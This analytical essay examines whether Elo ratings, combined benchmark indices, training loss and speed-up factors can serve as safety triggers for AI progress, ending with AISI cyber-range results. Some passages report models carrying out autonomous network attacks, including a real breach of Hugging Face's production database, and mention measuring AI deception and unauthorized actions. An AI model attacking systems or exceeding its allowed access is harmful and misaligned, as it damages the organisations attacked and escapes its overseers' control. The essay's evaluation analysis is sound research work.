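A rating can rise only as long as judges notice the improvement. Suppose that on some share $s$ of prompts the better model always wins, and that on the rest both answers are so good that voters choose at random. The better model wins $(1+s)/2$ of the contests, so its lead cannot exceed

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

| Prompts on which judges see a difference | Highest share of wins | Largest possible lead in points |
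|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | no limit |
| 90% | 95% | 512 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3 |

If Arena's visitors mostly ask for recipes, emails and short programs, a model that could also run a research laboratory might lead its predecessor by only 35 points. A trigger based on the level of the rating would then go off late or never, and one based on how fast the rating rises would indicate a slowdown while ability kept growing.

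The same table applies to games between near-perfect players. A draw counts as half a win for each side, so if 90% of games end in draws, even a player that wins all the remaining games can lead by only 35 points. Kelly writes that the difficulty of a game "scales with the level of competition", which is true until the competitors stop making mistakes that an opponent can exploit.

Models from three companies are within ten points of each other at the top of the GDPval-AA leaderboard. They may be equally good, or the judges may be missing differences between them. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5, is rated 1730 on the same leaderboard at its highest effort setting, 136 points below the leader. Comparing two documents is often easier than writing them, so a weaker judge can still be useful, but it may miss errors that it would make itself.

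Arena's voters showed no decline in their ability to pick the stronger model in 2024. On unchanged pairs with different ratings, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that favoured one side, and Chen and colleagues found no trend in this share from January to August. The share had fallen in the first months of their data, in 2023, but those months had few votes on a small set of models. The result is for pairs of older models, so it doesn't show whether voters can distinguish the best models of late 2026.

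Voters' growing harshness could still affect the ratings, depending on how a leaderboard counts "both are bad" votes. If each one counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's measured lead shrinks as these votes replace decisive ones, even if neither model changes. Based on the 2024 figures, a lead of about 83 points in January would have fallen to about 65 by August. A leaderboard can avoid this by leaving those votes out.

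### Selective testing

Companies have a strong motive to push their ratings up. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment depended on Arena's scores. Earlier in April 2025, Arena criticised Meta for entering a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters without making this clear. Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests, promised to add the publicly available version, and changed its policies, according to a statement that Willison reproduced.

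Researchers at Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion* later that month. It found that a few companies could test many private variants on Arena and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data. Even limited extra Arena data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms.

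Choosing the best of many variants raises a rating in two ways. First, the top score is partly luck. If 27 equally good variants each received 1,000 votes, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average, or about six weeks of progress at Arena's earlier pace. Fresh votes on the chosen model remove this error. Second, some variants really do suit Arena's voters better, and that advantage will remain in fresh votes. This is a problem for a trigger if the advantage comes from, say, a friendlier tone rather than greater ability.

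In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it planned improvements but disputed some of the study's facts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, while LMArena gave an official figure of 40.9% and said it was working with the researchers to amend such claims. Correcting that share would weaken the argument that the system favours companies with closed models, but it would not change the effect of choosing among 27 variants.

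As of October 2026, Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the public model has collected enough new votes. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score. A company that gets an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. These rules deal well with lucky scores and swapped models. But companies may still test several private variants, and Arena still shares conversation data from those tests with them, so they can still gain an advantage by fitting a model to voters' preferences. The April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let a company choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), but the October version no longer includes that permission.

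If a company had to pause work once its model reached a certain rating, it would benefit from a lower score instead of a higher one. It could keep its strongest model off the leaderboard or submit a less appealing variant. Arena's rules are meant mainly to prevent inflated scores, but for a safety trigger, a score that is too low is the more dangerous error because the trigger then goes off too late.

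### Preference and danger

Arena's votes measure how much people like a model's answers to the questions they ask. General ability helps with this, so ratings tend to rise as models improve. But a model could become much better at breaking into computer networks without its rating rising, because hardly any visitor would request an attack and check whether it worked. A model that refuses a harmful request may even lose the vote to one that complies. The votes might relate more directly to persuasion, though contests against people measure that better.

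Arena uses a separate measure for safety, the Alignment Index, which it introduced on 8 October 2026. The index covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion in sessions where AI agents do real work for users.

Werewolf comes closer to testing a dangerous ability, since a werewolf wins by deceiving the other players. Kelly presents the game partly as a safe setting for studying deception and the ability to detect it. But a rating from contests among models can miss improvements in these abilities. If every new generation is better at both deceiving and detecting, the werewolves' share of wins may stay the same while a person's chance of beating them falls. Contests against unchanged older models, or against people, would reveal the change.

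Two prominent published approaches to triggers don't use Elo-style ratings as thresholds. Karnofsky's proposed tripwires are specific dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's rate commitment refers to years of baseline progress. Other companies' safety frameworks might still use a rating threshold.

### Ratings anchored to people

A rating is easier to interpret when the rated pool includes people. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, gives its human contestants Elo-style ratings. A model that enters the same contests under the same rules gets a rating on the human scale, so a trigger can use plain terms such as "programs as well as the top 1% of contestants". The human contestants provide the comparison, so nobody needs to keep an old model running, although the contestants change over time and some may use AI.

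If a rating pool includes no humans, a high rating may mean only that the opponents are weak. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 language models played more than 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur. Some lost to random moves. A ranking of the 13 alone would still have put one model first, and its rating would have looked impressive if the scale started high enough. These may not be the same models as on Kaggle's leaderboard, and later models may play much better.

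Human pools are also limited, because once a model beats the best contestants every time, its results set only a lower bound on its rating, as a perfect score does on a benchmark. A rating anchored to people can therefore support a level trigger only up to the ability of the best human. To track a model beyond that point, the pool needs to include other models.

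## What do combined indices, training loss and speed-up factors measure?

An Elo-style rating needs fresh contests for every new model, while a combined index uses existing benchmark scores and so takes very little work to compute. Benchmarks take the place of opponents, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Training loss and speed-up factors don't depend on a collection of benchmarks.

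### How Epoch joins benchmarks

The best-known combined index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is the logistic curve again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

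Here $s$ is the predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and $C_m$ is the model's ability. The benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, is the ability at which a model scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is steeper when a benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual scores.

Many different sets of values fit equally well. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, as with Elo-style ratings, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI uses a different scaling that is meant to be easier to read. GPT-4's ability is 1.60 in the paper and 125.8 on the ECI, and GPT-5's is 2.65 and 150,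 so one unit in the paper equals about 23 ECI points.

To see how the joining works, suppose models A and B have taken an easy benchmark and a hard one, and model C has taken only the hard one.

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 18% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 38% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 5 |

The easy benchmark fixes the scale, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. A scores 50% on it, which means an ability of 0, and B scores 88%, which is log-odds of 2 and so an ability of 2. On the hard benchmark, A has log-odds of −1.5 and B has −0.5. B's ability is two units higher than A's and its log-odds are one higher, so the slope is 0.5 and the 50% point lies at an ability of 3. C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which is log-odds of 1, so its ability is two units above the 50% point, at 5.

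C's result depends on other models' scores. If B had scored 45% on the hard benchmark, the slope would be steeper and C's ability would be 3.8. The measured progress from B to C would shrink from 3 units to 1.8, although C's own score would not change.

Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because question-level results are missing for many benchmarks. As a result, a benchmark with 50 questions can count as much as one with 16,000, and splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Whoever chooses the benchmarks therefore influences the index, even if the formula is fixed.

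A single number also hides differences between a model's skills. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. They would score higher on an index with more coding benchmarks. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average, so one number captures most of what these tests measure.

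### The record and its revisions

By Epoch AI's figures, the highest ECI score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch estimate was about 15 points a year from April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In another Epoch analysis, researchers fitted several growth curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including the ECI, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

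Every new edition re-estimates all the models' scores together, so old scores can change. The revisions are small in the editions that can be compared. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 142.3 to 142.7, which is about ten days of progress at 14 points a year. The uncertainty within an edition is larger. The 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, or about two and a half months of progress.

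The length of the period matters as much for a rate trigger here as it did for time horizons. Epoch's table lists o1 at 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 at 147.1 in April 2025, a rise of 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 a year. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true rate could be from 7 to 20 points a year. Some of the error comes from benchmarks that both models took and probably cancels, but four months is still too short to distinguish the usual pace from one that is 50% faster.

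### Perfect scores

In the example above, C's estimated ability depends on its score on the hard benchmark. A score of 90% would raise the estimate from 5 to 7.4, a score of 99% to 12.2, and a score of 99.9% to 16.8. A score of 100% gives no best estimate, just as solving every long task sets no upper limit on a time horizon.

The same happens to a model with perfect scores on every benchmark in the index. Ho and colleagues' fitting program would still give a finite number because it penalizes large values, but the penalty would determine that number. The index therefore needs a steady supply of tests that the best models partly fail.

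Adding a very hard test doesn't immediately solve the problem. If all models score near zero on it, their results put a lower limit on its difficulty but give little information about how far above that limit it is. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Once models begin to score in the middle range, the difficulty estimate becomes more precise, and the strongest models' index scores may change as a result.

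GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 and almost none of FrontierMath Erdős. An index built only from these two benchmarks could place Astra's ability between their difficulties, but it could not measure how far apart those difficulties are. That would require models with mid-range scores on both benchmarks, or other tests of intermediate difficulty.

### What "twice as fast" means

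An index can show that one model is stronger than another even if a ten-point gain doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. A trigger based on the rate of progress, however, needs equal gains to represent equal progress. If each point near the top of the scale represents less progress than each point near the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration.

The benchmark scores can't settle whether points are equal steps. Suppose someone replaces each ability $C$ with $X = e^C$ and each difficulty $D$ with $Y = e^D$. The formula becomes

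$$s = \frac{X^{\alpha}}{X^{\alpha} + Y^{\alpha}}$$

Using $X$ instead of $C$ gives exactly the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark and keeps the models in the same order. But when $C$ rises steadily, $X$ rises exponentially. Other ways of stretching or compressing the scale work just as well if the formula is changed to match. The table shows the best model over two years on three such scales.

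| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second year compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$, as fitted | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 times as fast |
| $\log_2(1 + C)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | equally fast |
| $e^C$ | 1 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 10 times as fast |

A trigger set at double the earlier speed would go off on the first and third scales but not on the second, even though the benchmark results are identical. The fitted scale's one advantage is that a benchmark's curve has the same shape whatever the benchmark's difficulty. This makes it the natural choice for a statistician, but it doesn't make a one-point gain at 160 equal to a one-point gain at 130 in any sense that matters for safety.

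Comparing the index with something outside the benchmarks can test whether its steps are equal. Ho and colleagues found that, among models built with the same recipe, ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). In the first two generations of Meta's LLaMA models, ten times the compute added 0.41 and 0.46 units of ability, or about 10 ECI points. In LLaMA 3.1 it added only 0.28 units, or about 6 points. The later models may have used compute less well, or a unit may represent a larger step at higher levels of the scale. Each generation has only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

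Ho and colleagues also tested the index as an alarm for sudden accelerations. In simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in all models' rate of improvement within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If accelerations occur in one period out of five and the method catches all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

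On the historical data, the method found that the rate of progress rose in April 2024 from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. The new rate is 1.95 times the old one, just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues required for an acceleration. A modest change in the scale or in the choice of benchmarks could easily have raised the ratio to two or more.

### AECI and MCI

AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI. It can include results that no outsider has, because Anthropic can test models it has not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used AECI to estimate that Anthropic's progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes Anthropic's rate trigger, which is double the baseline rate.

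The choice of models changed the estimate. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), observes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Including internal models gives a company earlier warning, but everyone else has to rely on results they can't reproduce.

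Infobae reports that METR gave two reasons why the speed-up factor of 1.9 might be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may have improved more than on other work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Because the factor is a ratio, 1.9 becomes 1.6 if the normal pace is 20% higher than the measured baseline. The confidence interval also leaves out uncertainty about the scale, because it assumes that equal point gains are equal steps. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR was uncertain about the cause of the acceleration.

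A company's own index can also rise faster because the company is catching up with others. Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models. Catching up would set off a trigger meant to respond to faster progress at the frontier for the wrong reason, though it might rightly set off one meant to respond to how quickly the company's own models become dangerous.

METR also has an index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 update. One advantage of basing triggers on an evaluator's index rather than AECI is that the company that would have to change its plans doesn't control the index. But the MCI has the same two problems, because METR also needs tasks that the best models fail and a reason to treat equal gains as equal steps.

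### From index points to hours

Because the ECI still works where METR's task suite runs out of hard tasks, some people use it to estimate time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the 50% horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then checked it on the others:

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Here $h$ is in minutes. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives a horizon of three hours, which falls between METR's measurements on its two task suites. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks, so combining the benchmarks gives a better fit than a typical benchmark alone.

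In this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.3 ECI points. Naam describes a similar rule of thumb, that about five points double the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year doubles the horizon every 4.3 months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

A small error in converting index points to the horizon grows quickly the more points the conversion covers. The index rose by 41 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. At five points per doubling, the horizon would have grown about 300-fold, and at 4.3 it would have grown more than 750-fold. Even with a perfect conversion, o1's 2.8-point interval would span a factor of about 1.5 in the horizon.

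People most want a conversion for the models that METR can't measure well, so those models lie outside the data the rule is based on. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used AECI to estimate that the most powerful models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but TH1.1 has too few long tasks to check this. A converted figure alone should not set off a level trigger at 30 hours, although it is a good reason to start building longer tasks.

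### Training loss

Benchmarks measure what a finished model can do. Training loss measures something simpler, how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. Suppose three tokens appear in a text, and a model had given them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, $L$, is 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.2, so on average the model is slightly more uncertain than if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

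On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and that later stages mainly make use of what it learned there.

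The measurements use code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the models did not see in training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The perplexities in the table are calculated from the published losses, assuming those losses use natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | New ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
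| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, defined by perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He would like an industry standard to specify a first limit and what developers must achieve before crossing it. Such a limit would be a level trigger, in the terms used for other measures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

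Developers can measure loss during training, so it can give earlier warning than a benchmark of finished models. It is also finely graded, because every token contributes a probability instead of a right or wrong answer. If the loss on single tokens typically varies by about 1.5, a million independent tokens would give the average to within 0.003. Real tokens are not independent, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data, so its margin of error is wider.

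The largest weakness of loss is that it doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The ECI rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. A trigger based only on loss would not have detected most of that progress, and a developer that agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 could keep its base model at 0.71 and continue to improve it through other training.

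The link between particular losses and particular abilities is also looser than it might appear from the table, which covers only one company's models. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and thezvi objects that the mathematical results don't show that lower loss caused the abilities, since almost everything about the models was improving at the time. The table gives a reason to expect surprises at a loss of 0.70, but we can't tell from it what they would be, or whether another company's model would have the same abilities at the same loss.

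### Comparing losses between companies

Losses per token are hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. For example, two models might predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 250 nats, or about 361 bits (a byte is roughly one character of English). If one tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, the losses are 1.00 and 1.25 nats per token. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models the same loss, 0.36 bits per byte.

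This problem might even affect OpenAI's record, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer and OpenAI did not correct for them, the flat stretch after GPT-4 would partly be an artefact of the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. thezvi considers this possible but doubts it.

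Microsoft could compare its models' loss directly with OpenAI's because it had OpenAI's permission to use its evaluation data and the two companies' models use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said other companies may need to report bits per byte and use different test data.

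Even with loss measured in bits per byte, the test data can favor some companies. OpenAI's test consists of OpenAI's code, so models trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, will predict it better than a competitor's equally capable models. A limit shared by several companies would need a secret test set that covers more than one kind of text and that no developer has trained on. These problems matter much less when a single company tracks its own models on fixed data.

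### The floor

Loss can't fall to zero on real data, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason that appears in the code before it. The loss therefore has two parts:

$$L = H + G$$

$H$ is the entropy of the data, the loss of a perfect predictor, and $G$ is the gap between the model and that predictor. Training can reduce $G$ but not $H$. OpenAI doesn't know how large $H$ is for its data. As models' loss approaches $H$, it will fall more slowly, but Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as expecting each small gain to then correspond to a larger leap in intelligence.

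The size of a given fall in loss depends on where the floor is. The table compares two falls from OpenAI's figures, using two invented floors.

| Fall in loss | Share of the gap closed, floor at 0.50 | Share of the gap closed, floor at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 37% | 58% |
| 0.76 to 0.70 | 23% | 55% |

The second fall in raw loss is less than half as large as the first. If the floor is 0.65, the second fall closes almost the same share of the remaining gap as the first, and if the floor is 0.50, it closes a much smaller share. If each fall took a year, a rate trigger on raw loss would register a sharp slowdown with either floor. This is the equal-steps problem again, made harder because nobody knows where the floor is.

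A level trigger requires less knowledge of the floor. Developers can agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 on given data as long as they know that the floor is lower than 0.70, because otherwise no model would ever reach the limit.

OpenAI's loss curve fell much more steeply in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Raw loss tends to understate progress near its floor, so a faster fall at this low level is stronger evidence of acceleration in pretraining than a faster fall at a higher one would be.

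### Speed-up factors

A speed-up factor divides the old running time by the new one, so it has no maximum. Anthropic asks its models to make AI training code run faster, and reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. That is a 17-fold increase in 11 months, or a doubling every 2.7 months.

The same results look different when expressed as time saved. Going from 3 to 52 times the original speed cuts the program's running time from 33% to 1.9% of the original, so the share of time saved rises from 67% to 98%, which leaves almost no room for further gains on this measure. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone measuring acceleration has to decide whether equal multiples of speed are equal steps in ability. They probably are not, because the first improvements to slow code are usually the easiest to find.

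The factor also depends on how good the original program was. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the best AI model gained only about 1.5%, but it started from code that volunteers had already made many times faster. If it had started from the volunteers' first version, it could have achieved a large speed-up by rediscovering their improvements. A speed-up of 52 times is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how efficient the original program was. The factor has no formal upper limit, but the computer's hardware limits how fast the program can run.

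Speeding up a program is also different from speeding up research. If AI makes a share $q$ of the work $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - q) + q/k}$$

With $k = 52$, the results are these:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |
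| 100% | 52 times |

If AI does 50% of the work, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the overall speed of research. The speed-up on one task can therefore keep rising for years while research as a whole hardly gets faster. People may also reorganise their work so that AI does more of it, and the overall speed-up can then jump even though the AI has not improved.

Companies sometimes skip this calculation and ask their staff. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster in October 2026. For the whole company to work 12 times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 92% of the work, even if that part then took no time. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't make the company faster by the same factor.

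## Does a high reading show that a specific danger is near?

A high reading on a general measure is a good reason to look for dangerous abilities, but it rarely shows which ones a model has. A company that acts on a score infers first that the model could do something dangerous outside the test, such as breaking into a corporate network, and then that this ability will lead to harm. Harm also depends on who can use the model, what defences they meet, and whether anyone tries.

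The chance of damage is the chance that a model has a dangerous ability multiplied by the chance that the ability leads to damage. If 80% of models above some threshold could carry out a certain attack, and that ability led to serious damage within a year in 25% of cases, a reading above the threshold would mean a 20% chance of such damage. If that 25% figure were instead known only to lie between 5% and 50%, the overall chance could be anywhere from 4% to 40%, and a more precise score would not narrow that range.

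### The same model in different fields

A time horizon describes a model's ability in the fields the test tasks come from, which for METR are software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* measured time horizons on nine benchmarks from different fields. The horizon grew exponentially in most of them, but its doubling time ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. If two abilities started at a horizon of one hour and grew at those two rates, after two years the faster would reach about 780 hours and the slower about 2 hours 40 minutes. The models in that study are now old and the rates may have changed, but with a spread this wide, a rate measured in one field is weak evidence about a danger that depends on another.

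Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that, in the same period, the best AI systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. People scored about 73%. The best models' 50% horizon on METR's tasks was already an hour or more. AI could also do some tasks longer than that horizon, such as quickly finding information in texts that most people would need days to read.

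### Cyber attack

The case for a trigger is strongest for cyber attacks, because the test tasks are themselves small attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, computes a separate time horizon for these tasks. In each task described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

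In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. That estimate seemed fairly solid, because leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend.

At the February rate, the horizon would take 23 months, or almost five doublings, to grow from 16 minutes to 8 hours. A forecaster counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025 would have expected an 8-hour horizon in late summer 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend line, and six tasks are few, but even a horizon built for this one danger gave far less warning than its steady past growth had suggested.

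Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit also makes models comparable over time, but it means the reading understates what the same model could do with a larger budget, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the limit.

### From single tasks to whole attacks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A model that completed each step with 90% reliability, independently of the others, would finish the attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Models can retry failed steps, so real attempts fail less often than this, but a small gain in reliability can still turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works.

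Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. In the simple calculation, the success rate per step rose from 96.3% to 98.4%. Two equally good versions could easily differ this much by chance with only ten attempts each, but the later version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. A company that tested only at the first release would have missed the improvement.

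These networks were small and had no active defence, so AISI built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The goal was to recover an administrator's stored password data, and the designers planted no route to it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs.

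| Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

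A cyber range has a maximum score, and models had already reached it on this one when AISI published the results. Cost and speed still separate the two Astra models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and its median cost per success was $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. For $10,000, an attacker could pay for about 23 successful attacks with the older model and 60 with the newer one. The number of successful attacks per dollar has no maximum, and it is closely tied to the harm described in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals much but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

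### What stands between the range and a real attack

The second inference, from ability to harm, is weaker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A network setup mistake also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

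He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result is therefore better evidence of danger to a company with old software and no security monitoring than to a bank with a round-the-clock security team. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which will help show how much the setup mistake mattered.

The evidence no longer comes only from simulations. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes how a combination of OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its production database. This happened in July 2026, before AISI had reported any result from Zero Energy. The breach shows that models have successfully attacked a real network at least once, but it doesn't establish how reliably they could attack other companies.

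### Would a general measure have dated these steps?

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models' cyber ability into levels that require different safeguards. A "High" model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale cyber operations. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

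OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. In August the company said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned that level on 1 September. Both dates reflect OpenAI's caution as well as its models' abilities, so they don't show exactly when the models reached each level. AISI's later result, reported in CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, supports the second date because Zero Energy was a hardened target and the models received only a goal.

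At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the ECI rises by about eight points in the seven months between these dates. Nobody could have known beforehand that High and Critical were eight points apart, because nothing in the index refers to hacking. The index also showed no unusual jump. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the usual 14. This is an average over more than a year, so it doesn't rule out a shorter burst.

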